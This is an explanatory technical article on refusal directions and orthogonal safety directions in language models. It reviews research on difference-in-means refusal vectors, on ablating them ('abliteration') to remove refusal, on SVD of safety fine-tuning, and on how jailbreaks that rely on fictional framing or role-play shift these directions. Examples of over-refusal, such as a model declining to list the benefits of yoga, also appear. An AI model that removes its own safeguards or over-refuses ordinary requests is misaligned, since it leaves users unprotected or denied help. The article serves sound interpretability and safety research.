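# Orthogonal safety directions in language models and what they explain about jailbreaks

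## Directions in a model's activations, refusal and jailbreaks

Orthogonal safety directions are directions in a language model's activations, at or close to right angles to one another, that carry different effects of safety training. Researchers study them to learn what happens inside a model when it refuses a request, and why it sometimes answers the same request when it is reworded. This research requires full access to a model's internals, so nearly all of it uses open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

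A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It represents each token as a list of numbers, called the token's activation, which each layer of the model updates in turn. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) gives the length of this list as 4,096 for Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, and 8,192 for Llama-2 70B. Each list is a vector in a space with that many dimensions.

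Each layer updates the vector in two steps. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called an MLP processes each token separately. Both steps add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. What one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. A change to the residual stream can therefore affect everything the model computes afterwards.

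Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts such as truth or sentiment as directions in this space. A direction is a vector of length 1. An activation's projection onto a direction is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and it measures how strongly the activation points along that direction.

### Refusal, over-refusal and jailbreaks

Developers first train a language model on large amounts of text, which teaches it only to predict text. The result, called a base model, may answer a question with another question, and it does not refuse harmful requests. Developers then train it to follow instructions and hold a conversation, which makes it a chat model. Safety fine-tuning is the part of this later training that teaches the model to recognise or refuse harmful requests. Refusals are typically stock sentences that open with "I'm sorry" or "I cannot".

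Safety training can leave a model refusing harmless requests or complying with harmful ones. The first failure is called over-refusal, as when a model won't tell a programmer how to kill a process. One explanation, which *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) cites from earlier work, is that models take a lexical shortcut and react to an alarming word. Researchers measure over-refusal with collections such as XSTest, which contains 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. Jailbreaks exploit the second failure. They are prompts designed to make a safety-trained model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Some use role-play or persuasion, while others use strings of characters that a program has optimised and that are meaningless to a human reader.

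### Finding, adding and removing a direction

The simplest way to find a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests is to run the model on a set of each, record the activations at the same layer and token position, and subtract one average from the other. This is difference-in-means:

v = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

r = v / ‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v, so r has length 1. Averaging tends to cancel random variation within each set, but systematic differences between the sets remain, including ones the researcher did not mean to capture.

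Given a direction r and an activation h, there are two standard interventions. Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs, with a number α setting the strength:

h′ = h + αr

Ablation removes the activation's component along the direction, whatever its size:

h′ = h − (r · h) r

For example, let h = (2, 1, 3) and r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The projection r · h is 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2, so ablation subtracts 2r = (1.2, 1.6, 0) and leaves (0.8, −0.6, 3). The new vector's projection onto r is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The component along (0, 0, 1), which is orthogonal to r, stays at 3.

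Ablating r also changes the component of h along any direction that is not orthogonal to r. For example, the component along (1, 0, 0), whose cosine with r is 0.6, drops from 2 to 0.8. In general, the component along another direction s changes by the projection r · h times the cosine between r and s, so a small cosine means ablation has little direct effect on that component. This holds for one vector at one layer, and later layers can still mix components that were separate there.

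### Why near-orthogonality is common

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the vectors are at right angles. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly at right angles, so a cosine similarity near 0 doesn't by itself show that two directions correspond to separate mechanisms.

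Two random unit vectors are usually close to orthogonal when the number of dimensions, d, is large. If we rotate the axes so that the first vector lies along axis one, the cosine between them is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has a typical size of 1/√d, and it averages 0 because positive and negative values are equally likely. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) calculates a typical size of about 0.051 for 384 dimensions, which puts the angle within three degrees of 90. For 4,096 dimensions, the typical size is 1/64, or about 0.016, which puts the angle within one degree of 90.

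A cosine of 0.02 between a refusal direction and some other direction is typical of two directions chosen at random, so it is weak evidence that the two have distinct functions. One of them may have no function, and two orthogonal directions could both cause refusal.

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) compares the refusal direction with an "assistant axis", a direction tied to the model's identity as an assistant. The cosine between them was −0.12 in a Llama model and −0.06 in a Qwen model, while controls with a random direction all stayed below 0.05 in absolute value. The Llama cosine is more than twice the size of any control, so there is a weak relation to explain in that model, although the paper describes the two subspaces as largely independent.

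Real vectors are also not random draws. Luisto measured an average cosine of 0.27 among GPT-2's input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model. Random vectors in 768 dimensions would typically have cosines of about ±0.04. Difference-in-means removes any offset that all activations share, because subtracting one average from the other cancels it. Even so, 1/√d is only a first guide, and learning what a direction does requires intervening on it.

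### How researchers judge whether an attack worked

Such interventions need a measure of success. The usual one is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which a judge finds that the model complied. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the judge as a function J that takes a response and the request behind it and returns 1 or 0. Over n requests,

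attack success rate = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n

They argue that attack success rates from different studies often cannot be compared, because the studies measure different things under the same name. For example, an attack with a 10% chance of success on each independent try has a 65% success rate if a study counts the best of ten tries. The judge is another source of difference, since its verdict is only a proxy for whether the response did what the harmful request asked.

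Keyword matching, the judge that needs the least compute, looks for stock refusal phrases and counts a response as a successful jailbreak if it finds none. It always gives the same verdict on the same response. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses it as the primary measure for about 215,000 responses and also reports results from a model judge. But keyword matching can mistake a refusal for compliance, or compliance for a refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) give examples of both errors from models whose refusal direction they had removed. Asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, Llama-3 70B used no refusal phrase and explained that the Earth is round. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model opened with a refusal phrase and then supplied harmful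 content.

Model judges assess the content of a response. Some are general language models with grading instructions and others are classifiers trained for the job, and they differ in what they count as a successful jailbreak. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them with human labels on 400 responses. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of claimed successes that were real with the share of real successes the judge found, ranged from 81% to 93%. On a harder set without outright refusals, only 65% of the successes claimed by one widely used judge were real. Each false positive raises the reported attack success rate.

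The choice of judge model can change an attack's measured success rate, even when the grading instructions stay the same. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) reports success rates from 6% to 88% for one attack on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, depending on the judge. The attack was run separately with each judge, which also gave it feedback, so part of the gap may come from differences in the attack itself.

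Models with the refusal direction removed are an especially awkward case. On three of them, Davis and colleagues got success rates of 88–98% from phrase matching and 12–72% from a model judge. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Between keyword matching and a model judge it fell from 0.73 on the original models to 0.40 after ablation and similar edits, while two model judges agreed with each other at 0.82. (Kappa also drops when nearly all labels are the same, so not all of the fall need be the matcher's fault.)

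The matchers in these two studies erred in opposite directions. Davis and colleagues' matcher checked only how a response began and overcounted successes. Young's matcher, when it searched the full response, counted about 8 percentage points more refusals than the judge did, mainly because stock phrases appeared late in responses. A fall in refusal phrases after ablation therefore shows only that the model uses those phrases less often.

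### The single-direction result

Arditi and colleagues reported two scores for this reason. The refusal score is the share of responses that contain a refusal phrase, and the safety score is the share that Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, marks as safe. Their 2024 study, the starting point for most later work on refusal directions, covered 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

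For each model, "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" computes difference-in-means vectors from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, one at every layer for each formatting token between the user's instruction and the reply. This gives well over a hundred candidates in a model like Llama-3 8B. The paper then tests every candidate on a separate set of prompts and keeps the one whose ablation lowers refusal most, provided that adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests and ablating it hardly changes the model's output on harmless ones. It excludes the last layers, where a vector might work only by blocking the first word of "I cannot".

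Ablating the chosen direction at every layer and token nearly eliminated refusal. In Llama-3 8B, on 100 harmful requests, the refusal score fell from 95% to 1% and the safety score from 97% to 15%. The safety score may have fallen less because some of the new answers avoided refusal phrases without being harmful. Adding the vector at a single layer made the models refuse ordinary instructions. Gemma 7B, asked for three health benefits of yoga, replied that it could not provide the information because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Together, the two tests show that the direction was necessary for refusal and sufficient to cause it.

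Ablating the vector had mostly small side effects, with scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning falling by less than 1% on average. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, where all 13 models got worse, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B corrected the premise, while the ablated version offered reasons for the cover-up. Subtracting the vector suppressed refusal about as well as ablating it but did more damage to ordinary text, because subtraction also pushes activations for harmless prompts away from their normal range.

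Llama-2 7B evidently kept some capacity to refuse after the direction was removed. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the attack success rate for the ablated model was 80% without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation) and 23% with the default one, which tells the model to be safe. For Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference.

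The effect of removing a refusal direction also varies among newer models. Young removed one difference-in-means direction from several open models, while limiting how much the edit could change their other outputs. Refusal of harmful prompts fell from 77% to 47% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 90% to 74% in Qwen3.8-27B, a model from August 2026. It did not fall at all in Gemma-4-31B, although another kind of edit removed almost all refusal from that model. Each result comes from a single run, and repeating a run can change the figure by about 9 points.

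### What one average can hide

The selection procedure was designed to find one effective vector per model, and it did, but this doesn't show that there are no others. Successful ablation also doesn't show that the vector represents a single feature. Suppose harmful requests raise two orthogonal features, the first by 4 and the second by 3, and harmless requests raise neither. The difference-in-means is (4, 3), which normalizes to the direction (0.8, 0.6). Ablating this direction from a typical harmful activation, (4, 3), gives (0, 0). Both features disappear, so on typical prompts the experiment looks the same as it would if there were only one. But a request that raises only the second feature, (0, 3), becomes (−1.44, 1.92) and keeps nearly two thirds of that feature.

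The 2024 data show signs of such a mixture. Arditi and colleagues tested the refusal directions of four chat models in the corresponding base models. Harmful prompts already produced activations that pointed strongly along these directions, although base models do not refuse. At least part of the vector may therefore track the content of the request rather than the decision to refuse it. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that the meaning of their directions was unclear and that "harm" or "danger" might be a better name. The TruthfulQA losses also fit this explanation. Wollschläger and colleagues measured them again on seven models, found drops of 3 to 8 points, and reduced the loss by 40% on average by using a refusal direction found with a different method. That part of the loss came from the averaged vector and was not a necessary result of suppressing refusal.

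One could also test the average directly by checking how well it matches the individual differences that went into it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) does this for steering vectors in general, using the mean cosine between the average and each difference. The result depends on how the activations are paired, which is a problem for refusal because Arditi and colleagues drew their harmful and harmless prompts from unrelated collections that have no natural pairing. Their 2024 study left open whether its single average combines several features. Later work, including that of Wollschläger and colleagues, found several directions that affect refusal within a single model.

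## Splitting the effect of safety training into orthogonal directions

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared a model's activations on the same prompts before and after safety fine-tuning, rather than comparing two sets of prompts. They split the change in activations into orthogonal directions without deciding beforehand which features to look for.

### From activations to a matrix

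For each prompt, Pan and colleagues recorded the output of every layer at the position of the first generated token, once in the original model and once in the fine-tuned one. Call the first activation x and the second T(x). At each layer they looked for the matrix W and the vector b that best predict the second from the first, by minimising

average of ‖T(x) − (Wx + b)‖²

An affine map is a function of the form Wx + b. If fine-tuning had changed nothing, W would equal the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector as it is, and b would be zero. The change therefore consists of a part that depends on the input, (W − I)x, and a constant shift, b. Pan and colleagues call the span of the linear changes the safety residual space.

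They then applied singular value decomposition, which breaks any matrix into a sum of simple steps. Each step takes the input's projection onto a direction v, multiplies it by a number σ, and adds that much of another direction u:

(W − I)x = σ₁(v₁ · x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · x)u₂ + …

The numbers σ are the singular values, ordered from largest to smallest. The v's are the right singular vectors, and the u's are the left ones. For example, suppose a single step has σ = 2, v = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1). The projection of the activation (3, 1) onto v is 3, so the step adds 2 × 3 × (0, 1) = (0, 6), which gives (3, 7). The right singular vector determines which component of the old activation the step uses, and the left one is the direction in which the step changes the activation.

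Pan and colleagues used the right singular vectors as their safety directions. The first vector at each layer is the dominant direction, and the rest are secondary directions.

The decomposition makes the v's orthogonal for any model, so their orthogonality is not a finding about safety training. If fine-tuning strengthened two features with a cosine similarity of 0.6, the method would return two orthogonal mixtures of them rather than either feature on its own.

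### Counting directions with effective rank

Almost any matrix estimated from real data has thousands of nonzero singular values, most of them tiny. Effective rank is the smallest number of directions whose squared singular values add up to at least a chosen share of the total. Suppose the singular values are 3, 1 and 0.5. Their squares are 9, 1 and 0.25, which add up to 10.25, so the shares are about 88%, 10% and 2%. Reaching 85% of the total takes one direction, 90% takes two, and 99% takes all three.

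Pan and colleagues describe these as shares of the variance in the change. That is exact only if the original activations vary equally in every direction, which real activations don't. Even a direction with a large singular value contributes little to the variance if the prompts' activations hardly vary along it.

### Training a model to resist jailbreaks

Pan and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests, and trained it further, mainly to recognise jailbreaks that still worked on it. They used 1,300 harmful and 1,300 harmless examples. The harmful examples came from the StrongREJECT and AdvBench collections, and Pan and colleagues rewrote some of the StrongREJECT requests with known jailbreak methods. The harmless examples came from OR-Bench, a collection for measuring over-refusal. For testing, they held back 60 StrongREJECT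 requests, each rewritten with every jailbreak method, and 480 harmless prompts.

StrongREJECT also uses a language model to score how harmful a response is. The mean score across jailbreak attempts fell from 0.65 to 0.05, and refusal accuracy reached 90%. The starting scores for eight attacks in the paper's appendix average 0.38, so the 0.65 probably comes from a different selection of attacks.

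Pan and colleagues trained the model in two ways. The first was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. For harmful prompts, the preferred response was a refusal written by a much larger Llama model, and for harmless prompts, it was a helpful answer.

The second was supervised fine-tuning. The main text describes it as training the model to generate refusals, but according to the appendix the target output was a label marking each prompt as safe or unsafe. A model could learn to label requests unsafe without learning to refuse them. Training on labels also makes the harmfulness score harder to interpret, because a bare label contains nothing harmful and would score low even if the model would otherwise have complied. The supervised results may therefore be better evidence about recognising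 harm than about refusal.

There is also too little data to determine T uniquely. An activation in this model has 4,096 entries, so predicting each entry of T(x) involves 4,097 unknowns (one row of W and one entry of b). With one activation per training example, there are only 2,600 equations. Many different maps therefore fit the training prompts perfectly, and the directions depend partly on which map the fitting procedure returns. A good fit on those prompts would also not be evidence that the change is linear.

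### How the number of directions varies by layer

After supervised training, the effective rank was 1 in the first ten layers at every threshold Pan and colleagues tried. It peaked around layer 20 of 32 and returned to 1 at the last layer. After DPO, the effective rank kept rising through the last layer.

Pan and colleagues suggest that DPO's paired responses lead to more varied outputs. The labels offer a more specific explanation for the supervised model. At the position Pan and colleagues measured, that model outputs one of two labels, which a single direction is enough to separate. A model trained with DPO begins a full response there, which it can do in many ways.

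Some of DPO's extra directions may have little to do with safety. Pan and colleagues measured the model's perplexity on answers to ordinary instructions (lower perplexity means better prediction). It was 7.10 for the original model, 6.59 after supervised training and 8.42 after DPO. So DPO made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, and the decomposition would pick up that change too.

They interpret the rank of 1 in early layers as a sign that safety training neither introduced nor strengthened directions there. This doesn't follow, because effective rank measures how concentrated a change is, not how large it is. Multiplying every singular value by a thousand leaves the effective rank the same, so a rank of 1 is compatible with a large change along one direction.

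### The dominant direction and the probe

Pan and colleagues tested whether the dominant direction is related to behaviour by using it as a linear classifier. They projected activations onto it and used the result to predict whether the model would refuse or comply. They compared it with a "probe", their name for a refusal direction like that of Arditi and colleagues. Both predicted refusal with high accuracy in later layers, but the probe did better in early ones.

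Removing the dominant direction of layer 25 while the supervised model ran eliminated its ability to refuse, which supports the link between that direction and refusal. Perplexity on ordinary instructions rose only from 6.59 to 7.04. The dominant direction also seems to settle fairly early, since prediction accuracy levelled off after about layer 15. The probability assigned to the correct behaviour kept rising after that, so later layers apparently strengthen a distinction the model has already made.

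Pan and colleagues then searched the first 100 components at each layer for the one that best predicted refusal. In the early layers, this component came closer to the probe's accuracy than the dominant direction did, although the selected components all had near-zero cosine similarity with the probe. The best components taken directly from activations, rather than from the change in activations, predicted refusal poorly, so selection alone doesn't explain this success.

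They conclude that the probe is an aggregate of several safety directions, but its near-zero cosines with these components suggest that most of it lies outside their span. An equal mixture of ten orthogonal components would have a cosine of 1/√10, or about 0.32, with each. The squared cosines between the probe and a set of orthogonal components add up to the share of the probe's squared length that lies in their span. Even if all 100 cosines were 0.05, that share would be 100 × 0.0025, or 25%.

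A direction can predict refusal well and still be nearly orthogonal to the probe. Suppose the average activations for refused and answered prompts differ by (10, 0.5), and the second coordinate has a standard deviation of only 0.1 within each group. The cosine between this difference and the second axis is about 0.05, but the groups are five standard deviations apart along that axis, so a classifier that uses only the second coordinate would almost never be wrong. Its accuracy depends on how large the difference along the axis is relative to the spread along it, while the cosine depends on how large that difference is relative to the whole difference.

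The finding shows that information about refusal is available along more than one direction, but not that each direction affects whether the model refuses.

### Does every learned direction serve the training goal?

Pan and colleagues also state a theorem that every direction in the safety residual space helps the model meet its training goal. If training ends within a small distance ε of the best achievable value of the objective, then for every direction v in the space there should be two contexts whose representations differ by a positive multiple of v, with the model more likely to give the intended output in the second than in the first.

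The proof is by contradiction. It assumes that a converged model contains a direction for which no such pair exists. Projecting that direction out of the model's activations would then leave the model's outputs unchanged, and therefore the value of the objective too. Pan and colleagues conclude that a converged model cannot contain such a direction.

An idle direction does not contradict near-optimality, because the models with and without it have the same objective value. If one is within ε of the best, so is the other. Suppose the objective depends only on the first coordinate of a learned shift. Then a model that learned the shift (1, 0) and one that learned (1, 5) are equally good, and the argument does not rule out the second. Ruling it out would require another assumption, such as a penalty on unnecessary change, which the theorem's objective does not include.

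A direction with no effect on the training objective produces no gradient of its own, but training can still shift it. One weight affects many directions at once, so an update that improves a useful direction can also shift an idle one. It is therefore hard to repair the argument by pointing out that each update follows the gradient of the objective.

The proof has a second gap. Its definition of an idle direction also covers a direction that only makes the intended output less likely. Removing such a direction would change the outputs, but the proof assumes they stay the same.

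*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) provides evidence that safety training has side effects. Chopra fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model separately on safety data and on three other tasks, then analysed the changes with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features out of many thousands. For the safety-trained model, Chopra moved activations along unusually disruptive directions of change and listed the features that most often switched on or off. A language model then sorted these features by their descriptions, assigning 2 of 30 to safety at layer 7 and none of 10 at layer 22. The rest concerned reasoning, text structure, code and unrelated trivia, among other topics. The descriptions are machine-written and the numbers are small, but it would be surprising if all of these changes helped the model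 refuse.

### What the comparison cannot see

A feature that existed before fine-tuning and stays the same contributes nothing to W − I, however much the model relies on it. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this and give the recognition of toxic content as an example. But their description of the safety residual space as the span of directions developed during safety training is too strong, because the space can also include directions that existed before. If fine-tuning makes an existing feature 1.5 times as large, W − I contains that feature with a singular value of 0.5. The right singular vectors are also directions in the old activations, which W − I takes as input. In the example with (3, 1) and (3, 7), the first coordinate existed before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning added a link from it to the second.

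Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, give a sense of which features survive training unchanged. They compared base models with their chat versions and found that the direction separating true from false statements was nearly the same in both. In Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier built from the base model's direction worked about as well on the chat model as the chat model's own, with differences of less than 4 percentage points. The refusal directions, by contrast, had a very low cosine similarity. Ablating the chat model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while ablating the base model's direction only cut them to 95%. (The base model refused just 21% of these requests, so its refusal direction may have been a poor estimate to begin with.)

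Pan and colleagues started from the same chat model used in that experiment. It already had a working refusal direction, and their method would detect only what the extra training changed. This may be why their components look so unlike the probe, which detects everything that separates refused from answered prompts, whether or not it came from the extra training.

Non-linear changes are also invisible, or appear only in distorted form. Suppose fine-tuning adds a shift of size 1 when a request is both harmful and framed as fiction, and nothing otherwise. If the four combinations are equally common, the best affine fit is

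−0.25 + 0.5 × (harmful) + 0.5 × (fiction)

where each feature is 0 or 1. The fit predicts a shift of 0.75 when both are present and 0.25 when only one is. The decomposition would then suggest that harm and fiction each contribute on their own, although neither does anything without the other. Pan and colleagues leave out this non-linear error by definition. They also observed that some directions occasionally flip between layers, and that extending a direction too far degrades the text.

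### Is a low rank specific to safety?

Jain, Lubana and colleagues also found one large direction in an earlier paper, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024). They trained small models on an artificial language in which some combinations of task and subject counted as unsafe, and repeated some of the measurements on Llama models. As safety fine-tuning progressed, the largest component grew to account for about 62% of the variation among unsafe inputs, compared with 12% among safe inputs. The change in the weights also mostly affected unsafe inputs. When Jain and colleagues made that change larger than training had, the supervised models became more resistant to jailbreaks and did as well as before on safe inputs.

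One would expect that concentration on unsafe inputs from a safety mechanism. Low rank alone is weaker evidence, because other kinds of fine-tuning also produce it. Chopra decomposed the activation changes for all four tasks and found that one direction accounted for most of the variance in an early layer but much less in a late one.

| Fine-tuning task | Largest direction's share, layer 7 | Largest direction's share, layer 22 |
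|---|---|---|
| Safety | 89% | 20% |
| Logical inference | 79% | 33% |
| Tool use | 75% | 18% |
| Arithmetic | 68% | 17% |

This matches the increase in rank that Pan and colleagues found between the early layers and layer 20, and suggests that the increase is a general feature of fine-tuning. Chopra nonetheless argues that safety training is unusual because it is the only task that disrupts more features at layer 7 than at layer 22, with 30 at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the analysis lists ten features for each unusually disruptive direction, so these counts only reflect three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

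Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, similarly found a low-rank change in activations between base and chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Chat models normally receive prompts wrapped in formatting tokens that base models were not trained on, and this difference alone inflated the effective rank by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9. When both models received the same formatting, 12 to 17 directions accounted for 95% of the change on harmful requests. Contrasts unrelated to safety, such as English versus French, had ranks only 2 to 3 times as high in the two models tested.

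Much of that concentration came from a shift that all the prompts shared. After Nakamura subtracted the average change, the rank rose to between 76 and 80. That is large for 200 prompts, since the highest possible rank after the subtraction is 199, and a larger sample might raise it further. Both problems affect Pan and colleagues' results less, because their two models take the same formatting and b can absorb a constant shift. Their low ranks still need a comparison, such as the same measurement after harmless fine-tuning.

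The need for a comparison is even clearer for weights. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) counts the singular values of a fine-tuning update that exceed 1% of the largest, and finds that they make up 97% of the maximum possible number. The figure is 99.6% for the difference between two random initialisations of the same model, which is pure noise, so this measure barely distinguishes fine-tuning from noise. This doesn't contradict Pan and colleagues, because a high-rank change in the weights can still produce a low-rank change in activations.

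Nakamura also tested whether the largest directions matter most for behaviour. Ablating the top three cut the refusal rate from 99% to 0% in Gemma and from 96% to 54% in Qwen, but only from 97% to 80% in Llama. Ablating three random directions had almost no effect. In Llama, removing only the second-largest direction had no effect, and removing the top five left the refusal rate at 92%, higher than removing three did. Lowering it to 10% required removing about 20 directions. A direction's rank in the decomposition is therefore a poor predictor of its causal role, at least in Llama, the family that Pan and colleagues studied.

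### How much depends on the training method

If supervised training and DPO produce different numbers of directions, the geometry of refusal should vary with the training method. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tested this on Llama, Gemma and Qwen base models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. They trained each model in three ways, using ordinary supervised examples, supervised examples that include reasoning about safety, or a preference method called ORPO. They then computed a difference-in-means refusal direction for each resulting model.

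Each method produced a refusal direction different from the base model's and from those of the other methods. In all three families, the directions from ordinary supervised training and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning. In Gemma, the cosine between the ordinary supervised and ORPO directions fell from 0.8 to 0.72 over the late layers, so they remained quite close. The comparison with ORPO is not perfectly controlled, because ORPO needs paired responses and its training set had 11,179 prompts, against 20,000 for ordinary supervised training. The difference between supervised training with and without reasoning is more informative, because both used the same prompts.

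The directions that Pan and colleagues found therefore probably reflect their training methods as well as the model. The researchers also applied DPO to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. Harmfulness scores followed similar trends, but that doesn't mean the models have similar directions.

### Do these directions belong to safety alone?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* that no linear subspace is specific to safety. For five Llama and Qwen models, they applied singular value decomposition to the change in weights between each base model and its aligned or safety-tuned version. If the largest directions of that change were specific to safety, later training on harmful data should interact with them differently from later training on mathematics.

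It did not. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the models on each kind of data and kept only the part of the update along the largest directions. This made the mathematics models better at mathematics, and the harmful models more harmful, than keeping the same amount of the update along random directions. When they trained on a mixture with 20% harmful data and removed the part along the largest directions, harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. The results were the same for a model whose safety tuning used only DPO. *LoX* (2025) defines a safety subspace by the largest directions of the alignment update. These results count against its hypothesis that later fine-tuning erodes safety by counteracting those directions.

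The weight experiments are convincing about the largest directions of a weight update, but these are different objects from directions in activations. Ponkshe and colleagues' test on activations is less persuasive. For each set of prompts, they found the subspace that holds most of the variation in their activations, then measured how much these subspaces overlap. Two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with a set of mathematics problems. But two groups of activations can vary along the same directions and still be separated along a direction in which neither varies much. A linear classifier would easily distinguish such groups, as the dominant direction does for refused and answered prompts in Pan and colleagues' model.

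Safety training may therefore change behaviour through directions that also have other functions. If so, finding a direction in a safety experiment doesn't establish what it represents. To learn that, researchers have to test which inputs activate the direction and what the model can no longer do without it.

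## What the secondary directions respond to and what removing them does

Pan and colleagues trained a Llama model to label prompts as safe or unsafe. They traced directions in the model back to the words that activated them, and then removed directions while the model ran. They name each direction by its layer and rank, so L25-C1 is the dominant direction at layer 25 and L14-C6 is the sixth-largest at layer 14.

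### Tracing a direction back to words

To find out what activates a direction, Pan and colleagues adapted layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a number computed by a network among the inputs that produced it. The method works backwards one layer at a time, keeping the total constant. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), researchers first proposed it for convolutional networks and later extended it to transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

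The number to be divided here is the squared size of an activation's projection. For an activation x and a set of orthogonal directions v₁, v₂, …, the total relevance is

R = (v₁ · x)² + (v₂ · x)² + …

With a single direction, only one term remains. Suppose the projection is 3, so R = 9, and the layer below produced it by adding 5 from one input and −2 from another. Each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution, so the first gets 9 × 5/3 = 15 and the second gets 9 × (−2)/3 = −6, which still add up to 9. A negative score means the input made the projection smaller. Repeating this down to the first layer gives a score for every entry of every token's embedding, and a token's relevance is the sum of its entries' scores.

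The division becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 5 and −4.99, the projection is only 0.01, and the two inputs receive 500 and −499 times the total. Pan and colleagues' method uses the epsilon rule, which adds a small constant to the denominator. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) describes this rule as a way to stabilise small denominators. Because of the added constant, the rule preserves the total only approximately. Attention needs separate rules because it is not a simple weighted sum.

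The same procedure can link directions in different layers. Pan and colleagues stopped at an earlier layer instead of continuing to the tokens, and approximated the activation there as a mixture of that layer's largest directions. They assigned relevance to the amount of each direction in the mixture, rescaled the scores to exclude whatever the mixture failed to reproduce, and averaged them over the training examples. The resulting score estimates how much an earlier direction contributes to the projection onto a later one.

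These scores come from the squared projection, so −3 counts as much as 3, and a high score for a word doesn't by itself show whether the word makes refusal more likely. Conservation also fixes only the sum of the scores, which could be divided among the words in many ways. Removing a direction is therefore a stronger test of what it does.

### Why the output vocabulary is a poor guide

The logit lens is a simpler way to interpret a direction. A language model's last step multiplies the final activation by a matrix to score every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this matrix to a vector from an earlier layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that the result is approximate, because later layers may overwrite a top-ranked token or use information that doesn't appear among the top tokens.

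Earlier layers also may not represent information in the form the final matrix expects. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) notes that early layers' features may lie in different subspaces from the final layer's, and finds that common tokens dominate the predictions read from early layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) finds that the logit lens is biased towards some vocabulary items until the end of the network. The tuned lens corrects for this by training a small translation step for each layer.

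The logit lens estimates which next word an activation makes most likely. A right singular vector picks out the part of the old activation that fine-tuning used, and that part need not resemble any output word. This is the main difficulty with the safety directions, and a better translation would not remove it. Vectors can affect behaviour without being readable in this way, as *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) argues for vectors that make a model perform a task.

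For one direction, which Pan and colleagues associate with role-play, the logit lens gave little insight: it returned a fragment of a chatbot's name, two punctuation marks and a space. Relevance propagation returned words that were easier to interpret. This is a reason to prefer relevance propagation for forming hypotheses, but even a plausible list of words may not show what actually drives the direction.

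### The directions at layer 14

Pan and colleagues interpret four directions at layer 14 and estimate how much each contributes to the dominant direction at layer 25.

| Direction | What it appears to respond to | Relevance to L25-C1 |
|---|---|---|
| L14-C1 (dominant) | Harmful subject matter | 0.517 |
| L14-C2 | Hypothetical or fictional framing | −0.108 |
| L14-C5 | Mentions of a chatbot by name, common in role-play jailbreaks | 0.094 |
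| L14-C6 | A demand for an agreeable opening, combined with an imagined scenario | 0.086 |

The dominant direction at layer 15 has an interpretation similar to that of L14-C1, with a relevance of 0.582. So its largest contribution comes from its earlier counterparts, which respond mostly to the subject of the request. Role-play cues and demands for an agreeable opening add a little. Hypothetical framing contributes negatively, which Pan and colleagues interpret as making refusal less likely. If the scores add up to 1, as the rescaling suggests, the four directions in the table account for 0.589, and unlabeled layer-14 directions account for the remaining 0.41 or so.

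The interpretations are less certain than they appear in the table. The paper describes the top words as training tokens, but they all occur in one prompt that Pan and colleagues wrote by hand as an illustration. That prompt combines a harmful subject, a fictional frame, a chatbot's name and a demand that the reply open agreeably. A direction that responds to long prompts, or to instructions about how to reply, could highlight some of the same words.

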